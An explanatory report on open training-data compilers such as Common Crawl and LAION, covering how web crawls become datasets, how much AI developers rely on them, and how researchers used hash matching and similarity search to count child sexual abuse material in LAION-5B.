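# Open dataset compilers and accountability for what AI models learn

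## Who compiles the open datasets used to train AI, and how?

Open dataset compilers are groups that gather large collections of text or images, mostly from the public web, and publish them for others to use. Most are nonprofits, university teams or volunteers. Developers, meaning the companies and researchers who train AI models, download these collections as training data, the examples from which a model learns to write, recognise what is in a picture or draw one. Two compilers often come up in disputes over such data. Common Crawl, an American nonprofit, has saved web pages since 2008. LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German nonprofit, used Common Crawl's pages to make LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion images with captions, which it released in 2022.

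Because one collection can be used to train many models, people who want something kept out of AI often complain to the compiler. They may be publishers who never licensed their articles, or parents whose family photographs turned up in a dataset. The most serious case came in December 2023, when *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. Whether a compiler can keep such material out of every model by removing it once depends on how the material reaches those models.

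Web content usually becomes training data in stages. Someone puts a page on a website, and a crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows their links, saves a copy. A compiler selects material from the crawl and turns it into a dataset. A host, a service that stores datasets or models for download, makes the dataset available. A developer downloads it, often filters it again, and trains a model. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, the pictures were on millions of ordinary websites. Common Crawl saved the pages that displayed them, LAION selected the pictures' addresses, the company Hugging Face hosted the resulting list, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained on parts of it. Common Crawl both runs the crawler and publishes the data it collects.

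### What Common Crawl collects

Common Crawl sends out its crawler, CCBot, about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl ran for two weeks and captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed data (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). CCBot had never visited roughly a third of the addresses before. The August files take up about 108 tebibytes when compressed for download. According to Common Crawl, the whole archive, which goes back to 2008, now exceeds 10 pebibytes (10,240 tebibytes).

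CCBot cannot visit everything, so Common Crawl has to choose. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer about how. In 2023 they had a database of 25 billion addresses, and they ranked web domains by a measure from network theory, harmonic centrality. In its standard form, the score of a domain $x$ is

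$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from domain $y$ to $x$. A domain with three others linking to it directly, and two more at two steps' distance, scores 3 + ½ + ½ = 4. CCBot is likelier to visit high-scoring domains and fetches more of their pages. Common Crawl then adjusts the scores to favour addresses that are new or that CCBot has not visited for a while.

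Site owners can also limit what is collected by posting a small text file, robots.txt, that lists which crawlers should stay away from which pages. CCBot obeys it. The result is a lopsided sample of the web. Common Crawl says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it does not generally archive any website in full. Most of the text is in English, and Baack notes that Facebook has long blocked the crawler and the New York Times now does too.

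Common Crawl stores each crawl in three forms, which its *Get Started* page illustrates with the Wikipedia article on Saturn. The WARC file holds the page's code exactly as Wikipedia's server sent it, and technical details such as the time of the visit. The WAT file holds information about the page, including its title and links. The WET file holds only the plain text, which suits people who train text models. None of the three contains the pictures of Saturn, because CCBot collects the code that tells a browser where to find images but rarely collects the images themselves. Common Crawl describes its WARC files as "immutable once written", which matters a good deal to anyone who wants a page removed.

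Common Crawl crawls the web, as a search engine does, but it gives the pages away in bulk, free, mainly from Amazon's servers, to people who want to run programs over billions of them. It doesn't answer queries about what the pages say. A search engine's operator keeps its crawl private, uses it to rank pages and answer queries, sends readers to the live pages, and can drop a page from the results overnight. Common Crawl also does very little filtering. Its staff step in when the crawler gets stuck in a network of spam sites, but the director told Baack that sorting the content is up to whoever uses it, since a scholar of hate speech, for example, needs the hate speech left in. Baack adds that for this reason nobody trains a language model on the archive without filtering it first.

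### How LAION made LAION-5B

LAION's volunteers were doing that kind of filtering for images. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps below. In an invented example, a gardener posts a photograph of a wheelbarrow on a blog. The page's code contains the photograph's address and its "alt text", the description that screen readers speak aloud to blind visitors. The gardener has written "Red wheelbarrow full of pumpkins". CCBot then saves the page.

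1. **Extract.** The volunteers went through Common Crawl's WAT files for images that had alt text, and sorted the captions by language with an automatic detector. The wheelbarrow's address and caption land in the English pile. Nobody at LAION has the photograph yet.
2. **Fetch.** About 300 small cloud machines downloaded the images from their original websites, each getting through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. That is some 300 to 430 million links a day, so the 50 billion images in the starting pool would take four to six months, which fits the period LAION gives for the work, September 2021 to January 2022. The volunteers threw out captions of fewer than 5 characters and image files under 5 kilobytes. The wheelbarrow survives; the blog's tiny logo does not.
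3. **Compare.** The AI model CLIP, from OpenAI, turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers, and turns a caption into another such list, in such a way that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. If $u$ and $v$ are the two lists, their similarity is $\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. LAION dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. The wheelbarrow scores 0.31 and stays. Had the gardener typed "autumn sale, free delivery", the pair might have scored 0.12 and gone. This step removed around 90% of the pool.
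4. **Score.** A classifier gave each image an unsafe-content score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be sexually explicit. A second one estimated whether the image carried a watermark.
5. **Publish.** LAION released the records and left out the images.

The gardener's photograph ends up as one row among 5.85 billion:

| Field | Value in the invented record |
|---|---|
| Identifier | a long whole number |
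| Image address | the photograph's location on the blog |
| Text | Red wheelbarrow full of pumpkins |
| Width and height | 1024 × 768 |
| Similarity of image and text | 0.31 |
| Unsafe-content score | 0.01 |
| Watermark score | 0.03 |

Almost all of the selection happened in the comparison step, which tests only whether a caption fits its picture. An illegal or private photograph with an accurate caption passes as easily as any other accurately captioned picture. LAION separately used CLIP to try to screen out illegal images. It mostly left in sexual and otherwise offensive material but tagged it, so that each user could decide what to exclude. About 3% of images were tagged as sexual. The tags were decent but imperfect. In a test, an early version of the classifier caught 96% of sexual images and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless ones.

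Schuhmann and colleagues called the dataset unfinished, recommended it for academic research only and strongly advised against using it in products as it stood. But the list's licence, CC-BY-4.0, lets anyone reuse it for any purpose if they credit the source.

### Lists of links and stores of copies

LAION-5B consists of links to images, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original websites. LAION supplied a free tool for this, and Schuhmann and colleagues estimated that ten machines could download the whole collection in a week. Common Crawl's archive, by contrast, contains copies of the web pages themselves.

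Websites have more control over removing their content from a dataset of links than from a dataset of copies, which the compiler controls. If the gardener deletes the wheelbarrow photograph from the blog, anyone who later works through LAION's list gets an error instead of the picture, and neither LAION nor the host has to do anything. A page in Common Crawl's archive stays available after its author has taken it down, for as long as Common Crawl chooses to keep it. If LAION instead removes the link, the photograph is still on the blog, where the next crawler will find it. With either kind of dataset, a developer who downloaded the photograph in 2022 still has it.

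Links also stop working over time. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report on LAION-5B, checked a sample of the dataset's links in late 2023 and told Hendrix (2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*) that about 30% were already dead. Two developers who use the same list in different years therefore train on different pictures, and a later auditor cannot see everything an earlier developer saw. Even when a link still works, someone may have replaced the picture at that address.

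### Other compilers

The best-known open text collection after Common Crawl is probably the Pile, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI released in 2020. It combines books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and other chosen sources with Pile-CC, a filtered portion of Common Crawl. To make Pile-CC, EleutherAI trained a classifier on web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times, then kept the Common Crawl pages that resembled those pages. It set the cutoff for resemblance to get the amount of text it needed.

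Academic image sets are older and usually much smaller. MS-COCO has about 330,000 image-text pairs, and people labelled the images by hand. YFCC100M is an exception, with some 99 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, but its makers kept the users' own captions unedited.

Some AI laboratories also publish the crawls they have filtered for themselves. Google made C4 in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi followed with RefinedWeb in 2023, and Hugging Face with FineWeb in 2024. Here the developer and the compiler are the same organisation, and other developers who train on the data inherit its choices. For instance, Google dropped every page from C4 that contained a word from a list of obscenities, and according to Baack this also removed innocuous pages from LGBT communities.

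### Hashes and hash lists

The staff of a compiler with billions of images cannot look at them all, and they may not lawfully search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Compilers usually rely instead on hashes, short fingerprints that software computes from files. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), published by the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes two families of hashes.

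An exact (or cryptographic) hash identifies identical files. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* lists MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 as common methods. Changing one letter of a text gives an unrelated hash. For example, the MD5 hash of "hello" begins 5d41402a, while that of "Hello" begins 8b1a9953. Likewise, if the gardener saves the wheelbarrow photograph again at slightly lower quality, it looks the same to a person but its exact hash no longer matches.

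A perceptual hash is a code that describes how an image looks. A toy version shrinks a photograph to a grid of nine grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. A pale sky above a dark field gives 111000000. Brightening the photograph a little does not change the code, and cropping it may flip one digit. Software compares two codes and reports a match when few digits differ. Real methods such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA use longer codes and subtler measurements, and they can still recognise an image after someone has cropped or resized it.

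Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are fingerprints of abuse images that their analysts have already identified. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that keeps one of the main lists, describes matching in *Separating fact from fiction* as simply checking whether a hash is in the database. The person who runs the check never has to see a picture. In early 2023 LAION computed exact hashes of the images behind its links to guard against swapped pictures. LAION (2024) could therefore compare those hashes with child protection groups' lists and remove matches without opening any suspect links. However, exact matching misses altered copies, and no hash list of any kind helps find an image that no analyst has yet seen.

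### When a compiler is a chokepoint

People who want to regulate AI through its training data are looking for a chokepoint, a place in the supply chain where one rule affects many users at once. A compiler is one only if three conditions hold:

1. Much of the training data that developers use passes through it.
2. Developers cannot easily go round it.
3. A change to its dataset reaches the models.

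Several of the largest AI companies run their own crawlers and may not need a compiler at all. LAION published its software along with its list of image links, so a capable team could start again from Common Crawl and build something similar. Even when a compiler cleans a dataset, the change may not affect what models learn. Developers may keep using copies they downloaded earlier or models they have already trained. Or they may train a new model on the cleaned dataset and find that it has learned much the same thing from the remaining data.

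## How far do AI developers depend on these compilers?

Developers of open models (here, those who publish their training data as well as the finished model) get most of their text from compilers and would struggle to replace it. The largest closed developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, run their own crawlers and have other sources, so they could probably manage without a compiler. It is harder to tell whether they do, because they publish so little about their data.

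### GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion

The figure quoted most often for Common Crawl's share of the "training mix" of GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, is 60%. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that The New York Times used this figure in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI. Baack gives more than 80% for the same model, but that figure measures something different.

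OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists five sources with about 499 billion tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of one). Filtered Common Crawl pages supplied 410 billion of them, or 82%. But OpenAI did not draw on its sources in proportion to their size. It gave each one a sampling weight, the chance that the next piece of training text comes from that source, and it set Common Crawl's weight at 60%. GPT-3's training used 300 billion tokens, so the number from Common Crawl was about

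$$0.60\times 300\text{ billion}=180\text{ billion}$$

which is less than half of what OpenAI had collected from the archive. Wikipedia had only 3 billion tokens and a weight of 3%, or 9 billion tokens, so training went through it about three times. The 60% is therefore a share of the text that GPT-3 learned from, and the 80% is a share of the text that OpenAI had in store. Without Common Crawl, OpenAI would have had 89 billion tokens, and would have had to repeat them more than three times to train for as long.

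*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, argues that generative AI in its current form would probably not be possible without Common Crawl. Baack found that most of the language models other developers released before and after GPT-3, including Meta's first LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia, also relied heavily on filtered versions of the archive. This finding depends on the developers that describe their data. Some developers also used Common Crawl partly by convention. BigScience, a research workshop that began in 2021 to make a more open multilingual model, included a filtered Common Crawl dataset partly because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models.

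Stable Diffusion depended on LAION even more completely. The model card for its first version, a short document describing the model, lists only LAION data. The developers trained it first on the English part of LAION-5B, about 2.3 billion image-text pairs, then on 170 million high-resolution images, and finally on images that a classifier had scored as attractive. Even YFCC100M, an academic image set, was less than a twentieth the size of the English part of LAION-5B.

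### Open models in 2026

The most detailed recent inventory comes from Marin, a project at the organisation Open Athena that trains language models and publishes its data, code and results as it goes. Marin has about ten full-time staff. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes the project's largest model yet, which Marin began training in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Marin planned to train it for about three months on 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

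A team of ten can do this because other people have already gathered the text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that Marin started its most recent large run with 152 open datasets, containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the volume comes from four organisations: the American research institute AI2, the chipmaker NVIDIA, Hugging Face, and HPLT, a European Union project on language technology. They built their large datasets from public archives, including Common Crawl, the Internet Archive (a nonprofit library of saved web pages) and Software Heritage, which preserves program code. The other datasets are mostly small and specialised, such as collections of mathematics problems.

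Marin has fewer independent sources than the number 152 suggests. Held notes that many open datasets largely duplicate one another, often because their makers started from the same Common Crawl pages. Marin's staff removed 2.33 billion duplicate documents, about one in eight.

Someone who wants a page kept out of Marin's next model could complain to Common Crawl or to the laboratory that filtered the crawl (AI2 or NVIDIA), and complaining to the laboratory is likely to work sooner. Marin does not republish the datasets. Its software downloads them from their makers, so if a maker withdraws some data, the next download lacks it. For example, Hugging Face regularly removes code from its Stack v3 collection when programmers ask, and the code then disappears from Marin's later downloads too. If Common Crawl removed a page, nothing would change for Marin until the laboratory had rebuilt its dataset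 from the altered archive.

Newer methods have made Common Crawl more useful to open developers. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) introduced Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens made from Common Crawl. Compilers usually select good pages with fixed rules and simple classifiers. For Atlantic-CC, a language model receives a page's raw code and a plain-English description of useful training text, then either turns the page into clean text or discards it. Doing this for billions of pages would cost too much, so the team trained a chain of much smaller models to imitate the large one. The small models' decisions about which pages to keep match the large model's in 94.6% of cases.

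From the same pool of pages, the language model extracted 13.5 times as many tokens as the method behind DCLM, an earlier open dataset, and 1.3 times as many as the method behind NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. Models trained on the extra text predicted test text better, with up to 12.9% less error on a standard measure. Because methods differ in how much they keep, a page that one team's filter threw out may return in another team's dataset, as long as it is still in the archive.

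NVIDIA, one of the richest companies in the world, could pay for a crawler but used Common Crawl. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* describes a dataset of 6.3 trillion English tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote them. Much synthetic text consists of rewritten web pages, so developers who use it still need someone to supply the pages. Filtering also depends on the crawl because, as Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

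### What the largest developers use

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI all had their own crawlers by the time Baack wrote in 2024. By October 2026 the big companies had "seemingly moved on" from the public archives, in the words of Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*. Measurements of web traffic fit that description. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, handles traffic for more than 20% of the web and can count the requests that each crawler makes. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives these shares from Cloudflare's data on AI and search crawlers:

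| Crawler | Company | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Googlebot | Google | 41.9% | 23.8% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Bingbot | Microsoft | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| Applebot | Apple | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3.0% | 4.1% |

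These eight crawlers made about 84% of the requests in the 2026 period. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) found that Common Crawl's CCBot made 0.8% of AI-bot requests in September, several times its share in July. The gap was wider a year earlier, when Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) put GPTBot at 28.1% and CCBot at 0.1% in a count that excluded search engines' crawlers.

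These numbers measure crawler traffic, not shares of training data. A company's crawler may fetch the same news page many times, and Googlebot and Bingbot also collect pages for ordinary search. More importantly, a page that GPTBot fetches goes only to OpenAI, while a page that CCBot fetches once can go to every developer who downloads Common Crawl's archive. The traffic figures are good evidence that the big companies have a large supply of their own, but we can learn very little from them about how much those companies also take from Common Crawl.

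Google's supply is probably the most secure. It has access to about twice as much information as other leading AI companies, according to Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, because Googlebot collects pages for search and for AI together. A publisher who blocks it risks losing readers who arrive through Google's search results. (Cloudflare sells publishers tools for controlling crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in this complaint.)

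AI developers also buy text that no open compiler has. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. OpenAI says GPT-5's training data includes information from partners and users as well as the public internet. Google says it trained Gemini 3 on licensed data, data from users of its products and synthetic data, as well as data collected by its crawlers and public datasets that anyone can download.

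Developers that have an alternative don't necessarily stop using free sources. Tobitt reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both donated money to Common Crawl. *Common Corpus* (2025), which presents an open collection of text chosen to avoid copyright problems, lists Anthropic among the collection's users.

Compilers matter less in the later stages of training. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, which takes documents, and then trains it further on tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program. Hall argues that there is no public stock of tasks comparable to the public stock of documents. Each task needs an environment to act in, a goal, tools and a way to grade the result. For a bug fix, that means a working copy of the program from a particular date, a bug report, a programmer's usual software, and tests that pass once the bug is fixed.

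Public code archives rarely preserve all four. SWE-bench, a test of AI programming skill, began with over 90,000 proposed changes to 12 open-source projects. Of these, 11,407 came with both a report and a test, and only 2,294, about one in forty of the original changes, became tasks that would run. Hall thinks the work resembles manufacturing more than curation. If so, a growing part of what models learn comes from material that no web compiler has collected, though most of their general knowledge still comes from documents.

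### What developers disclose

European Union law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they are meant to follow, which sets what the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". In principle, the summaries could show how much closed developers take from compilers.

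In practice, providers' public summaries have done rather little to settle this question. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, checked them in August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that most providers name Common Crawl as a source, which is the best evidence that its use extends well beyond a few open projects. But most do not say which version they used. Each monthly crawl holds different pages, so a publisher cannot tell from such a summary whether a particular article was in the data.

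The summaries are also vague about quantity. Maynard, who compares them, notes that they give the size of the data only in broad bands, which can be sorted into three ranks. A reader who sees "Common Crawl" and a size band cannot tell whether the archive supplied 5% or 60% of a model's text.

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker lists some models for which AIAL could find no summary. They include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, several of Google's Gemini models, the image generator FLUX.2 and Google's video generator Veo 3.1. For FLUX.2 and Veo 3.1, there is therefore no summary to check for whether LAION's lists, or datasets made from them, are still in use.

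Open-source developers have disclosed more than the big companies, as Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports. The developers that outsiders can show to be using a compiler are therefore mostly those that chose to disclose it, and a count of known users will make it look as if mainly open projects depend on compilers. Better summaries of training data would help correct this, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a good account of a dataset's contents leaves out the standards and reasons people used to choose them.

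### What happens if a compiler closes

If Common Crawl closed, the supply of new pages would stop, but its existing data would not vanish. The compressed files of the August 2026 crawl would fit on six 20-terabyte hard drives. The whole archive would need about 560, which is a lot for a university department but very little for a company that trains large models.

If a compiler shut down, a closed developer with money would send out its own crawler more often and buy more licences. Crawling is getting harder. In the third quarter of 2026, 37% of crawler requests returned an error in the category that covers both refusals and pages that no longer exist, up from 14% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). But the large companies already run crawlers and can pay publishers who refuse them. For closed frontier models, a compiler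 is therefore a convenient source but probably not an essential one. Closing one might even leave publishers with more crawlers to deal with, because companies that had shared its archive would each collect the same pages themselves.

Open-model projects would have a much harder time. They could keep training on Atlantic-CC and similar datasets, which would slowly go out of date. They could turn to the Internet Archive, already the source of some open datasets, but that would replace one nonprofit compiler with another. Or they could use only text whose owners permit it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, or about 2 trillion tokens at roughly four bytes a token. That is plenty for a small model, but a training run as long as Marin's latest would have to go through all of it nine times.

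Hall writes that without continued access to the public archives "truly open LLMs cannot exist". Hall works on such models and has reason to put it strongly, but the numbers support the claim for open models at their current scale. Most of the data passes through a few compilers, and there is no easy way round them, so the first two conditions for a chokepoint are met. The organisations that filter the crawls are as much a part of the chokepoint as Common Crawl.

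Universities depend on these compilers even more. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a researcher may need a billion pages before starting a study, and that running a crawler is a lot of work. More than 10,000 research papers cite the archive, by Common Crawl's count, and many come from researchers who had no plan to train a large model. A university group would take a long time to rebuild something like LAION's list, and would need Common Crawl's files to start from.

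Research on the past often has no substitute for the archive, because a new crawler cannot fetch a page as it looked in 2012. The archive also lets outsiders study closed models, because when a developer names the crawl it used, anyone can look up which pages it contains. If the public archive disappeared, researchers without a copy would lose that check, though the developer would still have the data.

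## How was child sexual abuse material found in LAION-5B?

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, sent links from LAION-5B to a service that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. He then searched the dataset for pictures similar to each confirmed match. The work ran from September to December 2023 and produced the first count of child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Critics had already been warning about LAION's data for two years, mostly over other kinds of content.

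### Early warnings

LAION's first large dataset was LAION-400M, a list of 413 million English image-text pairs that it announced in August 2021. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, wrote in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (2021) that the group could not guarantee that Common Crawl's data was free of illegal content, and described the filters it had used to remove it. The announcement also reports a test in which volunteers labelled 3,456 entries by hand and compared their labels with LAION's automatic tag for sexual images. The tag caught 4 of the 12 sexual images and wrongly flagged 73 harmless ones.

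Schuhmann did not think this was an issue, because less than 1% of the images were sexual. But a small share of a huge dataset is a lot of images. If the sample was typical, LAION-400M had about 1.4 million sexual images, and the tag missed nearly a million of them. (With only twelve in the sample, these are rough figures.)

The first outside audit came within weeks. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed harmless words into LAION's search page and got pornography and pictures of sexual violence, especially for words related to women. A search tool can give a distorted picture of a dataset, so they also downloaded the full list of captions and addresses. They found that 16% to 34% of the entries whose captions contained each of three everyday words also had a sexual term in the caption or address. For the word with the highest share, LAION had tagged 79% of these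 11,782 entries as "unlikely" to be sexual. Some of the audit's sexual terms have innocent uses, so a fair number of the entries may have been harmless, but it is hard to believe that 79% were.

Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *ON HATE SCALING LAWS FOR DATA-SWAMPS*, tested whether LAION's data got better or worse as the collection grew. They compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B, which is more than five times as large. They took 100,000 random captions from each file in the two datasets, 3.2 million from the first and 12.8 million from the second, and ran them through a program that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful. It flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344% from the larger one, an increase of 15%. At that rate, all of English LAION-5B would have about 8 million flagged captions. The paper gives a more cautious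 increase of 12%, which compares the top of the likely range for the first dataset with the bottom of the range for the second.

One possible reason is that LAION had lowered its cutoff for how well a caption must match its image from 0.30 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues also suspected that LAION had drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl to find more image-caption pairs.

They then tested two CLIP models of the same design, one trained on each dataset. Each model had to match 597 portraits with one of eight labels: "human being", or seven insulting ones such as "animal" and "criminal". The share of faces for which "human being" came first fell from 18.6% with the smaller dataset, LAION-400M, to 9.4% with the larger. For Black men, "criminal" came first in 14% of cases with the smaller dataset and 77% with the larger. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and the datasets differed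 in more than their hateful captions, so we can't determine what caused the change. OpenAI's CLIP model, trained on a private dataset, ranked "human being" first for only 13.4% of the faces. This was worse than the LAION-400M model's result, but outsiders could not inspect OpenAI's data to find out why.

Both audits gave good reason to distrust LAION's tags and to expect more bad material in a bigger collection, but neither measured how much CSAM there was.

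### Why nobody had counted

People at LAION knew that the dataset might contain child sexual abuse material. In 2021 a researcher asked on the group's public chat server how it handled illegal data. LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that they had tried to remove it but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In their 2022 paper on LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues also wrote that harmful images were "likely to pass" the filters.

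Users also reported suspect entries. In August 2022, someone told Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, about an entry that seemed to describe something related to paedophilia. One of LAION-5B's engineers replied seven months later. The link was dead by then, but the engineer removed the entry because of its caption. Developers had been flagging images in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

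Anyone could download the list and read the captions, but captions are weak evidence. People write misleading ones, and an abuse image may have a bland one. Checking an image meant opening its link, which hardly anyone could do lawfully, because in the United States it is a crime even for researchers to search for or view such images. Thiel told Hendrix that anyone who stumbled on one would have had to report it, and that for these reasons the matter had stayed "in limbo".

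As a result, people could say in good faith that they knew of no problem. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and that nobody had found any. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) recounts that Schuhmann told Bloomberg in 2023 that he knew of none in LAION-5B but had not reviewed the data "in great depth".

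Checking random images would have been unlikely to find the material. By Thiel's eventual count, about one link in 1.8 million led to suspected CSAM. A hand check as large as the one LAION did in 2021 would have had about a 0.2% chance of including any such image.

### The Stanford search

Thiel's study began with a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found an entry with a caption that appeared to describe child exploitation. Stanford already used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service, to screen the social media posts it studied, so Thiel ran the first suspicious sample through it. There were no matches. Thiel then worked out a more systematic search, which combined several methods:

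1. Thiel chose where to look. PhotoDNA accepted about five images a second by default, and at that speed all 5.85 billion would have taken 37 years. Thiel therefore started with entries that were likelier than most to be CSAM, mainly those to which LAION's own classifier had given high unsafe-content scores. According to The Register, the team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset.

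2. The team sent the addresses of likely images to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's computers fetched each picture, computed its perceptual hash and compared that with the hashes of known CSAM. Stanford's computers never downloaded the images.

3. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose analysts may view such material. They confirmed the real cases, sorted them by type and threw out false alarms. This mattered for the next step, in which each confirmed image became the starting point of a new search. Thiel's example of a false alarm was a photograph of a toaster, which would have sent the search off after other toasters.

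4. Thiel looked for similar images. A nearest-neighbour search takes the list of numbers that CLIP gave one confirmed image and finds the entries whose lists are closest to it. It picks up pictures with a related subject as well as near-copies. In the first part of the dataset that the team searched this way, 27 matches led to 2,773 further results, MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports. Across the whole study there were hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which Thiel could then check with PhotoDNA.

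5. For images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, the team used a classifier from Thorn, an American child safety nonprofit. It estimates how likely a picture is to be CSAM, so it can pick out images that no analyst has seen before. The team ran it in a temporary cloud system and sent the addresses of the highest-rated images to C3P.

6. Finally, the team compared exact hashes. The dataset's records included fingerprints of the image files, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American reporting centre, gave the team access to its database of exact hashes of known CSAM. Exact hashes miss altered copies, but nobody needs to fetch a picture to compare them, so the method is fast and works even when the link is dead.

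The nearest-neighbour search was probably the cleverest part of the method, because it did not depend on LAION's scores. An abuse image with a low unsafe-content score would not have been in the first batch, but the search might still find it as a neighbour of a confirmed one. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images, and they reported the addresses to NCMEC and C3P so that the images could be removed.

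### How many images there were

Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. An instance here is an entry in the dataset, and some pictures appeared in several entries. For each billion links, that is

$$\frac{3{,}226}{5.85}\approx 551\ \text{suspected}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1{,}008}{5.85}\approx 172\ \text{validated}$$

These rates are minimums, because the team examined only a small part of the dataset closely and the rest may hold more. The 1,008 validated cases came from 32 million entries that Thiel had picked because they were the likeliest to contain CSAM. Scaling that count up in proportion to all 5.85 billion entries, which gives about 184,000 cases, would therefore not produce a sound estimate.

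The images were harmful to hold even though they were a small share of the dataset. Anyone who had downloaded all the pictures, even as late as 2023, had thousands of illegal images, according to Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media. Each shows a real child, and the repeated images show the same victims.

Thiel called the count a significant undercount, for four reasons: hash lists are incomplete, many links had died, nobody outside LAION had the pictures as they were when LAION collected them, and LAION's unsafe-content scores were not very accurate. The effect of dead links is the easiest to estimate. If the dead links, about 30% of those that Thiel checked, had led to CSAM as often as live ones, the 3,226 would be only 70% of the total, which would then be

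$$\frac{3{,}226}{0.70}\approx 4{,}600$$

This estimate is rough, since exact hash matching may already have identified some images behind dead links. But websites take abuse images down when they learn of them, so links to them have probably died faster than most. Thiel allowed for dead links by adding 30% to 50% to what the team could analyse.

Abuse images that were not on any hash list are much harder to count. Thorn's classifier helped, but the team used it on only some of the candidates. The team also found many sexual pictures that had probably been shared without consent, and in some of them nobody could tell whether the person was an adult.

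When asked how large the real number might be, Thiel said his "gut feeling" was two to five times what the team had found. Since the team had found 3,226 suspected instances, that would be roughly 6,500 to 16,000.

LAION thinks such guesses are far too high. In 2024, while cleaning the dataset, it compared its exact hashes with 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), and with others that Thiel supplied. LAION reported 2,236 matching links, or 382 per billion. It called this a "strict upper bound" on the links to CSAM known to its partners, and said the count "clearly refutes" claims of many thousands.

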